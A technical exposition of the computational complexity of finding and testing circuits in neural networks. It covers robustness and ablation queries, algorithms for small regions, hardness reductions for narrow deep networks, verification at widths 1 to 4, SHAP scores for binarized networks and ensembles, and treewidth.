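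The definition covers every set of up to $k$ neurons because deleting more neurons can do less damage than deleting fewer. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network combines the values of six components by XOR, and two of the components cancel out because they compute the same value. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one flips the result whenever their shared value is 1. This cannot happen on Boolean inputs in a network without negative weights, because deleting a neuron there cannot raise any value after it. For such networks, testing the sets of exactly $k$ neurons is enough, which takes a single run if $k = |H|$.

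### Why the unrestricted query is hard

When $H$ is the whole network, the answer to the robustness query is "yes" if every deletion of at most $k$ neurons preserves the output. The answer to the ablation query is "yes" if some deletion of at most $k$ neurons changes it. The two queries always have opposite answers, so they are *complements*.

Adolfi and colleagues prove by another reduction from clique that ablation is NP-complete, so robustness is complete for the complementary class, coNP. A "no" answer to a coNP problem has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For robustness, this evidence is a set of neurons whose deletion changes the output. A "yes" answer has no comparably short evidence in general, unless NP equals coNP.

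Ablation is W[1]-hard even with bounds on the depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the weights, the biases and $k$, so robustness is coW[1]-hard under the same bounds. An algorithm for either query also solves the other if its answer is reversed, so neither is FPT in these quantities unless FPT equals W[1]. Bounding $k$ does place both queries in XP, just as bounding circuit size does for the basic query.

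### An algorithm for small regions

The number of neurons in $H$ is a better parameter, because the rest of the network can be any size. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Run the full network on $x$ and record its output.
2. For each set of at most $k$ neurons in $H$, delete the set, run the remaining network on $x$, and compare the outputs.
3. Answer "no" at the first difference, or "yes" if there is none.

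Since $H$ has $2^{|H|}$ subsets, the running time is at most $2^{|H|} \cdot n^c$, which makes the query FPT in $|H|$. (Adolfi and colleagues use the cruder bound $|H| \cdot |H|^{|H|}$ in their proof, which is enough for the theorem but gives about $10^{27}$ runs instead of a million when $|H| = 20$.) Neurons outside $H$ make each run longer but don't add runs. A bound on $|H|$ therefore lets the rest of the network grow, unlike a bound on the total number of neurons.

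The next table gives the number of runs and the time they take at a thousand runs per second.

| Neurons in $H$ | Deletions of any size | Time | Deletions of at most three neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about $10^6$ | 17 minutes | 1,350 | 1.4 seconds |
| 30 | about $10^9$ | 12 days | 4,525 | 4.5 seconds |
| 40 | about $10^{12}$ | 35 years | 10,700 | 11 seconds |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ | out of reach | about 167 million | 46 hours |

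The runs are independent, so a thousand machines could search the 40-neuron region in about 13 days. A 50-neuron region would take them about a thousand times as long. The right-hand columns show how much a small $k$ helps in practice, even though it does not make the query FPT.

Testing all the subsets once answers the query for every value of $k$, because the smallest deletion that changes the output has one neuron more than the largest $k$ for which the answer is "yes". The same pass also finds the smallest number of neurons in $H$ that is enough to preserve the output when everything outside $H$ stays. For a test set of several inputs, the running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

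If $H$ lies within the last hidden layer, we can test robustness without enumeration by using the sorting method for networks with one hidden layer. For each output neuron, we delete the $k$ neurons of $H$ that most support its current value and check whether it flips. This test remains tractable with many output neurons because a change in any one output breaks robustness, so we can check each output separately. Searching for a sufficient circuit is NP-hard with many output neurons, even in networks with one hidden layer, because the circuit must get all the outputs right at once.

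The proof skips deletions that leave no path from the input to the output. If this is applied literally, a network can pass the test for a region that contains an entire layer, even though deleting that layer destroys the output. Counting such deletions as failures takes no extra computation and is probably what an analyst wants.

### The global version

The global query requires the output to stay the same on every possible input. The same algorithm works if it compares the networks on all $2^i$ Boolean inputs for each deletion, which takes at most $2^{|H|+i}$ comparisons. For a region of 20 neurons in a network with 10 inputs, this bound is about a billion. If the input is instead an image of 784 black or white pixels, the bound is about $10^{242}$.

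Adolfi and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on whether global robustness is FPT in $|H|$ alone. The main text states that robustness is FPT in $|H|$ for both the local and the global version. The summary table lists the global version as an open problem for $|H|$ alone, and as FPT only when the number of input neurons is also a parameter. The theorem in the appendix also requires both parameters.

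The appendix correctly requires more than $|H|$, because the global query is coNP-hard even when $H$ contains a single neuron. The query therefore cannot be FPT in $|H|$ unless P = NP, which settles the case that the table leaves open. To prove hardness, we build a network that computes a given logical formula, with the formula's variables as inputs. We add one neuron $h$ to the last hidden layer with bias 1 and no incoming weights, so its value is always 1. The output neuron computes the AND of the formula's value and $h$, so the network outputs the formula's value when $h$ is present and always outputs 0 when $h$ is deleted. Deleting $h$ therefore preserves the output on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding this is coNP-complete.

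Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves a closely related result about inputs. Given a compact circuit with Boolean inputs, it is coNP-complete to check whether one can drop a single input without losing information that the circuit's decisions depend on. Simas also compares local and global answers for a trained digit classifier that receives each image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out images, but fifteen are necessary over all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of block values.

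Simas did not have to check all 4.3 billion combinations, because the classifier is built from decision trees. Its leaves divide the possible inputs into boxes with one prediction each, and comparing the boxes answers the question. For neural networks, Hadad and colleagues use verifiers, programs that try to prove a property for a whole continuous region of inputs. Their greedy search took an average of 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, depending on the dataset, when a verifier checked each deletion, and less than a third of a second when it used sampled inputs. With a verifier, even the 1,350 deletions in the first row of the table require substantial computation.

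### What the choice of region leaves out

The algorithm takes $H$ as given, so the user must choose beforehand which neurons to test. One choice is a circuit that a heuristic has found. If deleting that whole circuit leaves the output unchanged, the network has another way to produce the behaviour, and the circuit is at best one explanation among several. Another choice is a group of neurons that the heuristic rejected. Adolfi and colleagues connect robustness with the search for false negatives, neurons that matter but that a discovery method left out. But the rejected neurons usually make up most of the network, so $H$ is not small if it includes all of them.

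Dividing the network into small regions does not solve this, because neurons in different regions are never deleted together. Fifty regions of 20 neurons cover a network of 1,000, and testing every subset of each region takes about 52 million runs. But only 9,500 of the network's 499,500 pairs of neurons, less than 2 per cent, lie within a single region. In the toy network, the region containing $p$ and $q$ passes for $k = 2$ and the region containing only $r$ passes for $k = 1$, but deleting $p$ and $r$ together changes the output.

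The neurons in $H$ may also produce the behaviour in the intact network even when the test returns "yes", because other neurons can replace them once they are removed. Suppose a neuron $a$ produces the behaviour and, through a negative weight, holds a second neuron $b$ at 0. When $a$ is removed, $b$ becomes active and produces the same output. The test therefore returns "yes" for both $H = \{a\}$ and $H = \{b\}$. It shows that the behaviour depends on these neurons only if $H$ contains both.

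Language models contain components that behave somewhat like $b$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 small on sentences that it must complete by choosing the correct name from two. Several attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, copy the correct name to the end. One documented backup head contributes only 0.07 to the model's preference for that name while the main heads are present, but 0.21 after they are removed. Anyone who chose $H$ by the size of contributions in the intact model would probably have left this head out.

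There is some dispute about what such heads do before the deletion. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) objects that earlier work mostly looked for compensating components after a deletion, and argues that these components already act as counterweights to the deleted heads in the intact model. On this view, part of the apparent repair is the counterweights weakening once the heads they opposed are gone. A robustness query has the same answer on either reading, but only a spare that takes over, not a counterweight that weakens, is a second mechanism for the behaviour.

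*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that this kind of compensation can run out. The experiment removed ten retrieval heads from the language model Pythia-410M one at a time. As the contribution of the remaining retrieval heads shrank, the net response of the backup heads grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less and less. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression was left to remove. The experiment followed only one order of removal and measured contributions, not whether the model's answer stayed the same, so it is not a robustness test in the sense used here. Still, it gives a reason not to assume from a "yes" for one $k$ that the network would survive a slightly larger deletion.

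A "no" for $H$ also holds for every larger region containing $H$, because the search has found a specific set of neurons whose deletion changes the output, and the larger region includes that set. A "yes" may not hold for a larger region, so the sensible next step is to add the most likely backups to $H$ and test again. Adding five neurons to a region of 20 multiplies the number of runs by 32, but at a thousand runs per second the search still takes less than ten hours.

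## Narrow networks with many layers

If only width is bounded, a network can have any number of layers but only a few neurons in each. Adolfi and colleagues' theorems do not settle this case for sufficient circuits, because their hardness proofs use wide networks and their algorithm also requires bounded depth.

A later paper, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), does not settle the question because it fixes the depth and is about choosing an architecture, not finding a circuit in a given network. A short reduction settles it, at least for networks with two output neurons, and is based on how the most natural algorithm fails.

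### The layer-by-layer algorithm

Each layer of an MLP depends only on the layer before it, so a search can work through the network from input to output, storing after each layer the activation vectors that the circuits built so far can produce. Two circuits that produce the same vector can continue in exactly the same ways, so the search needs to store only the smaller one. A layer of $w$ neurons has at most $2^w$ subsets to keep, so each stored vector has at most $2^w$ successors.

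A network with 100 hidden layers of three neurons has $2^{300}$ circuits, about $10^{90}$. If no layer has more than a thousand distinct activation vectors, for example because each activation can take only a few values, the algorithm takes about 800,000 steps.

With activations of unlimited precision, the number of possible activation vectors can double at every layer. This happens in a chain where hidden layer $i$ has two neurons. One carries a running total. The other is optional and has a bias of 1 and no incoming weights, so its value is always 1. It connects to the next running total with weight $2^i$, so it adds $2^i$ to the total if it is kept. With three layers, the possible totals are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ different totals, or about $10^{15}$ for fifty layers, because the binary digits of each total show which optional neurons were kept.

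This growth occurs even with small weights. If each layer doubles the running total and its optional neuron adds 1, no weight exceeds 2, yet the total after $L$ layers can be any whole number from 0 to $2^L - 1$.

This algorithm fails on the chain, but the search is not necessarily hard. Suppose the output neuron only tests whether the total reaches some threshold. The later optional neurons contribute the most, so the smallest circuit keeps just enough of the last ones to reach it. We can find that circuit without listing any totals.

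### Two thresholds make the search hard

The search becomes hard when the outputs check the total against both a lower and an upper bound. The reduction starts from a variant of the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete: given $n$ whole numbers, can we choose $k$ of them that add up to $T$? For the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 9, with $k = 2$ and $T = 8$, the answer is "yes", and 2 and 6 are the only pair that works.

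The network has one hidden layer for each number and three neurons in each hidden layer. Two of them carry running totals, $A$ and $B$, and the third is an optional neuron with the constant value 1. Keeping the optional neuron for a number $a$ adds $a$ to $A$ and $10 - a$ to $B$. The input neuron, which receives the value 1, starts both totals at 100. One output neuron tests whether $A$ reaches 108, and the other tests whether $B$ reaches 112. (With each threshold half a unit lower, it does not matter where the step function sends 0.)

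| Numbers kept | Total $A$ (needs 108) | Total $B$ (needs 112) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 122 | 118 | 1, 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 108 | 112 | 1, 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 107 | 113 | 0, 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 111 | 109 | 1, 0 |
| 6 and 9 | 115 | 105 | 1, 0 |

The whole network has 15 neurons, and the circuit can have at most 13. Dropping any running-total neuron would lose the initial 100, which the four numbers together cannot replace. The circuit therefore needs all eight running-total neurons, the input and the two outputs, which leaves room for two optional neurons.

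Every optional neuron adds exactly 10 to $A + B$. This sum starts at 200 and must reach at least 220 to pass both tests, so the circuit must keep two optional neurons. With two, $A + B$ is exactly 220, so if either total exceeded its threshold, the other would fall short. $A$ must therefore be exactly 108, which means the two numbers add up to 8.

The general construction replaces 10 with a large constant $K$ and 100 with a starting value $H$ greater than $nK$. The thresholds become $H + T$ and $H + kK - T$, the size bound becomes $2n + k + 3$, and the rest of the argument is the same. The basic query is therefore NP-hard at width 3, even with one input neuron and two output neurons, so it is para-NP-hard when width is the parameter.

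Also bounding the largest weight and bias does not help. Because weights may be fractions, we can divide both totals and their thresholds by $H$, which makes every weight at most 1 and every bias less than 2. On input 0, the totals never receive their starting value, so both outputs are 0 in the network and in all its circuits. The same proof therefore covers the global query on Boolean inputs.

To avoid neurons that are active without receiving any input, a fourth neuron in each layer can carry the value 1 forward from the input and feed the optional neurons. If the last of these carriers adds another $H$ to each output, and the thresholds are raised to match, every circuit must include all the carriers.

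The proof works only if the numbers have many digits. If the numbers are small, few different totals are possible and the layer-by-layer algorithm solves the query quickly. With 100 numbers of at most 1,000, for instance, $A$ takes at most about 100,000 values, and $A$ and the count of numbers kept determine $B$.

The search is easy at width 1 because each layer has a single neuron. Removing a neuron cuts off everything before it, so only the unbroken run of neurons just before the output matters. With $L$ hidden layers, there are $L + 1$ such runs to test. The reduction does not cover networks of width 2 or networks with a single output neuron.

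### Verification at widths 1 to 4

The closest published results on narrow networks are about verification, the question of whether some input makes a network produce a given output. Earlier hardness proofs used a separate neuron for each variable of a logical formula, so the networks became wider as the formulas grew. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) encode the whole formula in a network of constant width (neurons per hidden layer) that takes a single real number as input. They ask whether any input makes the network output 0.

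| Width | Encoded inputs only | Any input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that width 2 is NP-hard as well.

A network with one real input computes a function made of straight pieces, and we can verify it by checking each piece. At width 1, every layer either preserves or reverses the order of its possible inputs, so the function never switches between rising and falling. It has at most $2L + 2$ pieces for $L$ layers, and the inputs that give 0 form a single interval. Networks of width 2 or more can fold the input line back on itself, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

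*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* had already shown that deciding whether a one-input network ever has a positive output is NP-hard when both depth and width can grow without limit. It also argues that checking every piece is close to the best possible method. That argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it has been unsupported since October, but the NP-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis.

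### How one number holds a truth assignment

Bournez and colleagues reduce 3-SAT to verification by writing a truth assignment as a number in base 4. The first digit after the point stands for the first variable, the second digit for the second variable, and so on, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For three variables that are true, false and true, the number is 0.131 in base 4, which is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{16} + \frac{1}{64} = \frac{29}{64}.$$

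A network of this kind computes only continuous functions, so it cannot read the first digit of an ordinary binary number, which jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. With the digits 1 and 3, the encoded numbers lie between 1/4 and 1/2 if the first digit is 1, and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 3. No valid input falls between 1/2 and 3/4, so the network can change its output gradually there. The function that reads the first digit equals 1 up to $x = 1/2$, then $8x - 3$ up to $x = 3/4$, and 3 from there on.

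To move to the next digit, the network multiplies $x$ by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read. It then adds that digit back as the last digit, so after a full pass $x$ has its original value again for the next clause.

A second number, $p$, records which clauses fail. Before each clause, the network replaces $p$ with $3/4 + p/4$, which puts a 3 in front of the existing base-4 digits. If one of the variables makes the clause true, the network subtracts 3/4, which changes this digit to 0. After the last clause, $p$ is 0 only if every clause is true.

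Take the formula "($y_1$ or not $y_2$) and (not $y_1$ or $y_2$)", whose clauses have only two variables to keep the example short. If $y_1$ is true and $y_2$ is false, $x$ is 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. The first clause sets $p$ to 3/4. The network reads the digit 1, which makes the clause true, and resets $p$ to 0. Meanwhile $x$ becomes $4 \cdot 7/16 - 1 + 1/16 = 13/16$, or 0.31 in base 4, and after the second digit it is 7/16 again. The second clause sets $p$ to 3/4 once more, neither digit makes this clause true, and the output is 3/4. The four possible assignments give these results:

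| $y_1$, $y_2$ | Base 4 | Input $x$ | Output $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.11 | 5/16 | 0 |
| true, false | 0.13 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| false, true | 0.31 | 13/16 | 3/16 |
| false, false | 0.33 | 15/16 | 0 |

Each layer has to hold $x$, $p$ and one intermediate value, so three neurons are enough. The depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

With a small addition that counts the failed clauses, the same construction yields several more results at width 3 on encoded inputs. For example, counting the inputs that give 0 is #P-complete. It is also NP-hard to distinguish a network whose lowest output is 0 from one whose lowest output is nearly an eighth of the number of clauses.

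### Filtering out the other inputs

On the full interval, almost every input is invalid. For example, 3/8 is 0.12 in base 4, and the digit 2 has no meaning. An invalid input might produce the output 0 even when no assignment satisfies the formula, so the network needs a way to detect invalid inputs.

Bournez and colleagues use a map $F$ that removes the first base-4 digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise returns 1. Once the value is 1, it stays 1. For two variables, applying $F$ twice takes 7/16 to 3/4 and then to 0, while it takes 3/8 to 1/2 and then to 1. After $n$ applications, the result is 0 only for the $2^n$ valid encodings. Each application splits every accepted point into two nearby ones, and the word "fractal" in the paper's title refers to this self-similar pattern. A network of width 2 can recognize these exponentially many points by repeating the same few layers $n$ times, without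 a separate neuron for each point.

$F$ is not continuous, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and at 3/4. The network replaces each jump with a steep slope of width $\varepsilon$, and these slopes let a few invalid inputs through. For example, the slope just below 1/4 takes every value between 1 and 0, so it sends some input to 3/4, which the next application sends to 0.

These false zeros are harmless because each lies very close to an encoding that is too short, such as 0.1 when there are two variables. Another subnetwork treats missing digits as 1, so it handles a false zero near 0.1 almost exactly like 0.11. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, 0.11 also fails some clause, and the output stays well above 0. A fourth neuron per layer carries the filter's result past the clause tests to the output, where the network adds it to the number of failed clauses. Width 3 leaves no room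 for this neuron, and it is an open question whether some other arrangement would work.

The price is extreme precision. Small errors grow exponentially on their way through the clause tests, so for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses the construction sets

$$\varepsilon = 4^{-(m^2 + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)}.$$

For two variables and two clauses, this number is about $10^{-12}$. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, it has about 145,000 zeros after the decimal point. A polynomial-time reduction can output such a number, but no ordinary training run would produce it. Even the encoded inputs need two bits per variable, so a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about twelve variables.

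### Running a narrow network repeatedly

In November, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) extended the idea to networks that receive their own output as the next input. It proves that a fixed network of width 4 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Of the network's four numbers, one holds the part of the machine's tape to the left of its reading head, a second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third is scratch space. The fourth starts at 0 and becomes permanently positive once the machine reads an invalid digit, so it performs the fractal filter's check one digit at a time.

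Verification then becomes harder as the number of repetitions grows, even though the width stays at 4. Here, verification means deciding whether some starting point in a given region reaches a target region within $T$ repetitions. This problem is NP-complete if the input writes $T$ as a row of $T$ marks. If the input gives $T$ in binary, twenty digits can encode a million repetitions, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a limit on $T$, no algorithm can solve every case, because the problem includes the halting problem. Only the first result applies to an ordinary network, because its number of layers is fixed. That result gives a second proof that verification is NP-complete at width 4.

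Bournez, Cohen and Wurm conclude that the difficulty of verification increases with depth and not with width. This fits the proofs, but they concede that a worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Their construction multiplies a number by 4 each time the machine moves along its tape, so an error of size $\delta$ becomes about $4^k \delta$ after $k$ moves. They expect the repeated version to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs. They also suggest a different parameter, the number of *unstable* neurons, which are active on some inputs in the region and inactive on others. This number largely determines how long exact verifiers take in practice, and it can be small in a wide network.

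### What carries over to circuits

Verification searches over inputs, while a local circuit query searches over subsets of neurons, so a hardness result for one does not automatically apply to the other. Hardness does carry over to circuit robustness, where the search covers only deletions within a chosen region.

The reduction puts a chain of $n$ optional neurons in front of the network that tests the clauses. Neuron $i$ writes the $i$-th digit of $x$, which is 3 if the neuron is present and 1 if it is deleted. The region consists of these $n$ neurons, and deletions can be of any size. The possible deletions therefore give all $2^n$ truth assignments, and the rest of the network tests each one. The output neuron is 1 when $p = 0$ and 0 otherwise. With nothing deleted, every variable is false. If this assignment satisfies the formula, we already know the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise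 the output is 0, and some deletion changes it exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Circuit robustness is therefore coNP-complete at width 3, even with one input neuron and one output neuron.

The same trick fails for sufficient circuits because the search for them may remove any neuron, including those that test the clauses. If a circuit drops the neuron that carries $p$ just before the output, $p$ counts as 0 and the formula appears to be satisfied. The subset-sum network avoids this problem because each of its running-total neurons carries a starting value that the circuit cannot replace.

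For global queries, much depends on which inputs count. Adolfi and colleagues use Boolean inputs, and the input layer is part of the width. A network of width $w$ therefore has at most $2^w$ Boolean inputs, and comparing a given circuit with the network on all of them is fast when $w$ is small. (For the same reason, there are at most $2^w$ candidate sets in a search for a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values determine the output.)

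With real inputs, even this comparison is hard in a narrow network. The reduction starts from the width-4 network for a formula, whose output is never negative and is at least 1/2 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. It adds a neuron with the constant value 1 to the last hidden layer, and a new output neuron computes half of that value, minus 1/4, minus the old output. The new output therefore equals 1/4 minus the old output, which is positive for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Without the added neuron, the new output is always negative. The circuit that omits this neuron therefore matches the network on every input from 0 to 1 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so checking a single proposed circuit is already coNP-hard at width 5.

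## Low-precision activations and sparse connections

The subset-sum network is only three neurons wide, but it is hard to search because different choices of neurons can produce exponentially many totals. If each activation can take only a few values, a narrow layer has few possible states, and the layer-by-layer algorithm becomes fast.

### One table per layer

Suppose every neuron outputs 0 or 1, as happens when the hidden layers use a step function instead of max(0, z). The network has $L$ layers of at most $w$ neurons, and the input is fixed. A deleted neuron and an inactive one both contribute nothing to the next layer, so we can record both as 0. Each layer then has at most $2^w$ possible activation vectors.

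For each vector, a layer's table lists the fewest neurons a circuit can keep up to that layer and still produce that vector. The algorithm fills in the next table by trying every subset of the next layer's neurons for each listed vector. In the last table, the entry for the network's own output is the size of the smallest sufficient circuit.

Each of the $2^w$ vectors has at most $2^w$ successors, so the search takes about $L \cdot 2^w \cdot 2^w$ steps. For $w = 3$ and $L = 100$ that is 6,400 steps, while the network has up to $2^{300}$ subsets of neurons. The one-input query is therefore FPT in width alone for networks with 0/1 activations.

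A small example has five hidden neurons, and its input neuron has the value 1. In the first hidden layer, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 1 if the input is. In the second, $d$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ both are, and $e$ is 1 if $c$ is. The output is 1 if $d$ or $e$ is. After the second hidden layer, the table has four entries:

| Values of $d$, $e$ | Fewest hidden neurons kept | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | none |
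| 0, 1 | 2 | $c$, $e$ |
| 1, 0 | 3 | $a$, $b$, $d$ |
| 1, 1 | 5 | all |

The last three entries give the correct output, and the cheapest of them keeps $c$ and $e$.

Low precision does not help without a bound on width, because every hidden neuron in the clique construction already outputs 0 or 1.

With $p$-bit activations, each neuron takes up to $2^p$ values, so a layer of width $w$ has up to $2^{pw}$ activation vectors. Each vector still has at most $2^w$ successors, because the only choice is which neurons to keep. At a billion steps per second, the computation for a network of 100 layers and width 3 takes about 13 seconds with 8-bit activations and about seven years with 16-bit ones.

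For a list of $q$ inputs, the table has up to $2^{pwq}$ entries per layer, one for each combination of activation vectors that a circuit can produce on the whole list. With 0/1 activations, width 3 and five inputs, that is at most 32,768 entries. With a hundred inputs, the bound is $2^{300}$, which equals the number of subsets in the 100-layer network. The query is therefore FPT in width, precision and number of inputs together, but the method is practical only for short lists.

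Even for one input and one-bit activations, the worst-case running time is impractical at realistic widths. For 100 layers, the bound is about 30 hours at width 20 and more than 3,600 years at width 30. The digit classifier of Méloux and colleagues had layers of 128 neurons, which would give about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible vectors per layer. An implementation needs to store only the vectors that some circuit produces. There may be far fewer of these, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

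### Scores for input features in binarized networks

Width and precision play similar roles in a different query, which asks how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations, are a popular answer. For a set $S$ of features, let $V(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their given values and the others vary at random. With $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

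$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr).$$

This is the average change from fixing feature $i$, over all orders of fixing the features. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two features are both 1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the input (1, 1), the average output rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when we fix one feature and to 1 when we fix both. Each feature gets half of the total rise, or 3/8.

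Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied how hard these scores are to compute exactly for *binarized neural networks*, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. They obtained three results:

- With depth as the parameter, the problem is para-NP-hard, and one hidden layer is enough.
- With width as the parameter, it is in XP.
- With width and a measure of sparsity as parameters, it is FPT.

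The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one hidden neuron per clause. Each hidden neuron is active when at least one of its clause's three literals is true, and the output neuron is active when all the hidden neurons are. The SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, so they can be used to count the assignments that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard. Each hidden neuron uses only three inputs, so limiting the connections into hidden neurons does not make the scores easy to compute.

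The sparsity measure in the third result is the *reified cardinality* $R$, the number of inputs that must match the signs of a binarized neuron's weights to activate it. "Sparsity" is a slightly misleading name, because $R$ does not count connections. A neuron with a thousand connections has $R = 1$ if a single match activates it. With a hundred connections and no bias, $R$ is about 50, since about half the inputs must match.

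The algorithm relies on counters. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, a counter reads the input features one at a time and adds up the matches, stopping at $R$. A neuron that needs two matches among three features has a counter with the states 0, 1 and "2 or more". We can follow all eight inputs at once by recording how many of them are in each state:

| Features read | Count 0 | Count 1 | Count 2 or more |
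|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Four of the eight inputs activate the neuron. For a hundred features, the same method takes a hundred such updates instead of $2^{100}$ evaluations.

With $W$ neurons in the first hidden layer, the algorithm runs $W$ counters side by side, which gives up to $(R+1)^W$ joint states. The final joint state determines which of the $W$ neurons are active. The algorithm then looks up the output in a table with $2^W$ rows, which it has filled in by running the rest of the network on every possible activation pattern. The result is a *tensor train*, a chain of small arrays with one link per feature. The algorithm can sum over all inputs and all sets of features link by link, so it computes the exact scores in polynomial time.

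Five neurons have about a thousand joint states when $R = 3$ and about 345 million when $R = 50$. Since $R$ can grow with the number of features, parameterizing by width alone gives only XP membership.

Marzouk and colleagues exclude the input neurons from the width. The theorem is useful because this lets a narrow network have thousands of features. Under Adolfi and colleagues' definition, which counts input neurons, a narrow network has few Boolean inputs, and one could compute the scores by enumeration.

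It applies only to scoring input features, since it never removes a neuron. But the counters can be combined with the table algorithm to search for circuits. They list every activation pattern that some input produces in the first hidden layer, at most $2^W$ of them. A circuit keeps all the input neurons, so its first-layer neurons have the same values as in the full network. It therefore matches the network on every input exactly when it matches on every listed pattern, so the table algorithm can use these patterns as its list of inputs.

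This makes the global sufficient-circuit query FPT in hidden width and $R$ for binarized networks, regardless of the number of inputs. However, the table grows very quickly with width. At width 3 there are at most eight patterns and the table has up to 17 million entries per layer, while at width 4 it can have about $10^{19}$.

### A few large models or many small ones

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each prediction. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so an ensemble of linear classifiers is a network with one hidden layer. Each classifier is a hidden neuron, and the number of classifiers is the hidden width.

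Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, analysed five queries about which input features determine an ensemble's prediction. All five remain hard even when the component models are linear models, decision trees or neural networks, each of constant size.

Limiting the number of models, $k$, helps with decision trees but not with linear models. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the prediction.

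| Query | $k$ decision trees | $k$ linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the prediction? | XP, coW[1]-complete | coNP-complete at $k = 2$ |
| What is the smallest change that can flip it? | XP, W[1]-hard | NP-complete at $k = 2$ |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-hard at $k = 1$ | Sigma-2-complete at $k = 5$ |
| What share of inputs with these feature values keep it? | XP, #W[1]-complete | #P-complete at $k = 1$ |
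| What are the SHAP values? | XP, #W[1]-hard | #P-hard at $k = 1$ |

For trees, the algorithms go through combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Each combination fixes the vote for all inputs that reach those leaves. If each of the $k$ trees has at most $m$ leaves, there are at most $m^k$ combinations, so when $m$ is constant, every query in the table except the third is FPT in $k$, even with a huge number of features. With 3,000 leaves in total, three trees of 1,000 leaves have $10^9$ combinations, while 300 trees of ten leaves have $10^{300}$. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter.

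An ensemble of two linear models is already hard to query because the weights can have many digits. The proof reduces from subset sum, as it does for narrow networks. When the weights are small whole numbers, the last two queries can be answered in polynomial time for a single linear model, but they remain #P-hard for ensembles of many such models. If both the number of models and their weights are small, an algorithm can keep a running total for each model, as the counters do for binarized neurons.

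None of these five queries involves choosing hidden neurons. The corresponding circuit problem would be to find the fewest models whose votes are enough to give the same result. For a single input and one output, the sorting method for networks with one hidden layer solves this problem quickly.

### Treewidth

Width can overstate the difficulty of a search when many connections are missing. For example, a network with 1,024 input neurons might have exactly two incoming connections for each later neuron and at most one outgoing connection for each neuron. Its layers would then shrink from 1,024 neurons to 512, 256, and so on down to a single output. With 0/1 activations, the table algorithm would have to handle up to $2^{512}$ vectors in the first hidden layer.

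But the branches of this network share no neurons, so we can treat them separately. For each neuron, we only need to store the smallest number of neurons in its branch that gives it the value 0 and the smallest number that gives it the value 1. We compute a neuron's two entries from the four entries of the neurons that feed it. The search takes a few thousand steps.

*Treewidth* measures how close a graph is to allowing this kind of search. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025) gives the standard definition. A tree decomposition arranges groups of the graph's points, called bags, in a tree. Any two joined points must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any given point must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any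 decomposition of the graph. *Pathwidth* is the same measure with the bags arranged in a line.

A tree has treewidth 1, since each bag can hold just a point and its parent. A square grid with $k$ points on each side has treewidth $k$, even though each point is joined to at most four others. Sweeping across the grid from left to right, replacing the points of a column one by one with their right-hand neighbours, gives bags of $k + 1$ points. A search that stores one bit per point therefore needs up to four entries per bag for a tree, but up to about two billion for a 30-by-30 grid.

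Few connections per neuron do not guarantee a small treewidth. Random graphs in which every vertex has three edges typically have a treewidth proportional to their number of vertices. Training a network so that most of its weights are zero may leave it with a similarly large treewidth, unless the remaining connections separate into loosely linked parts.

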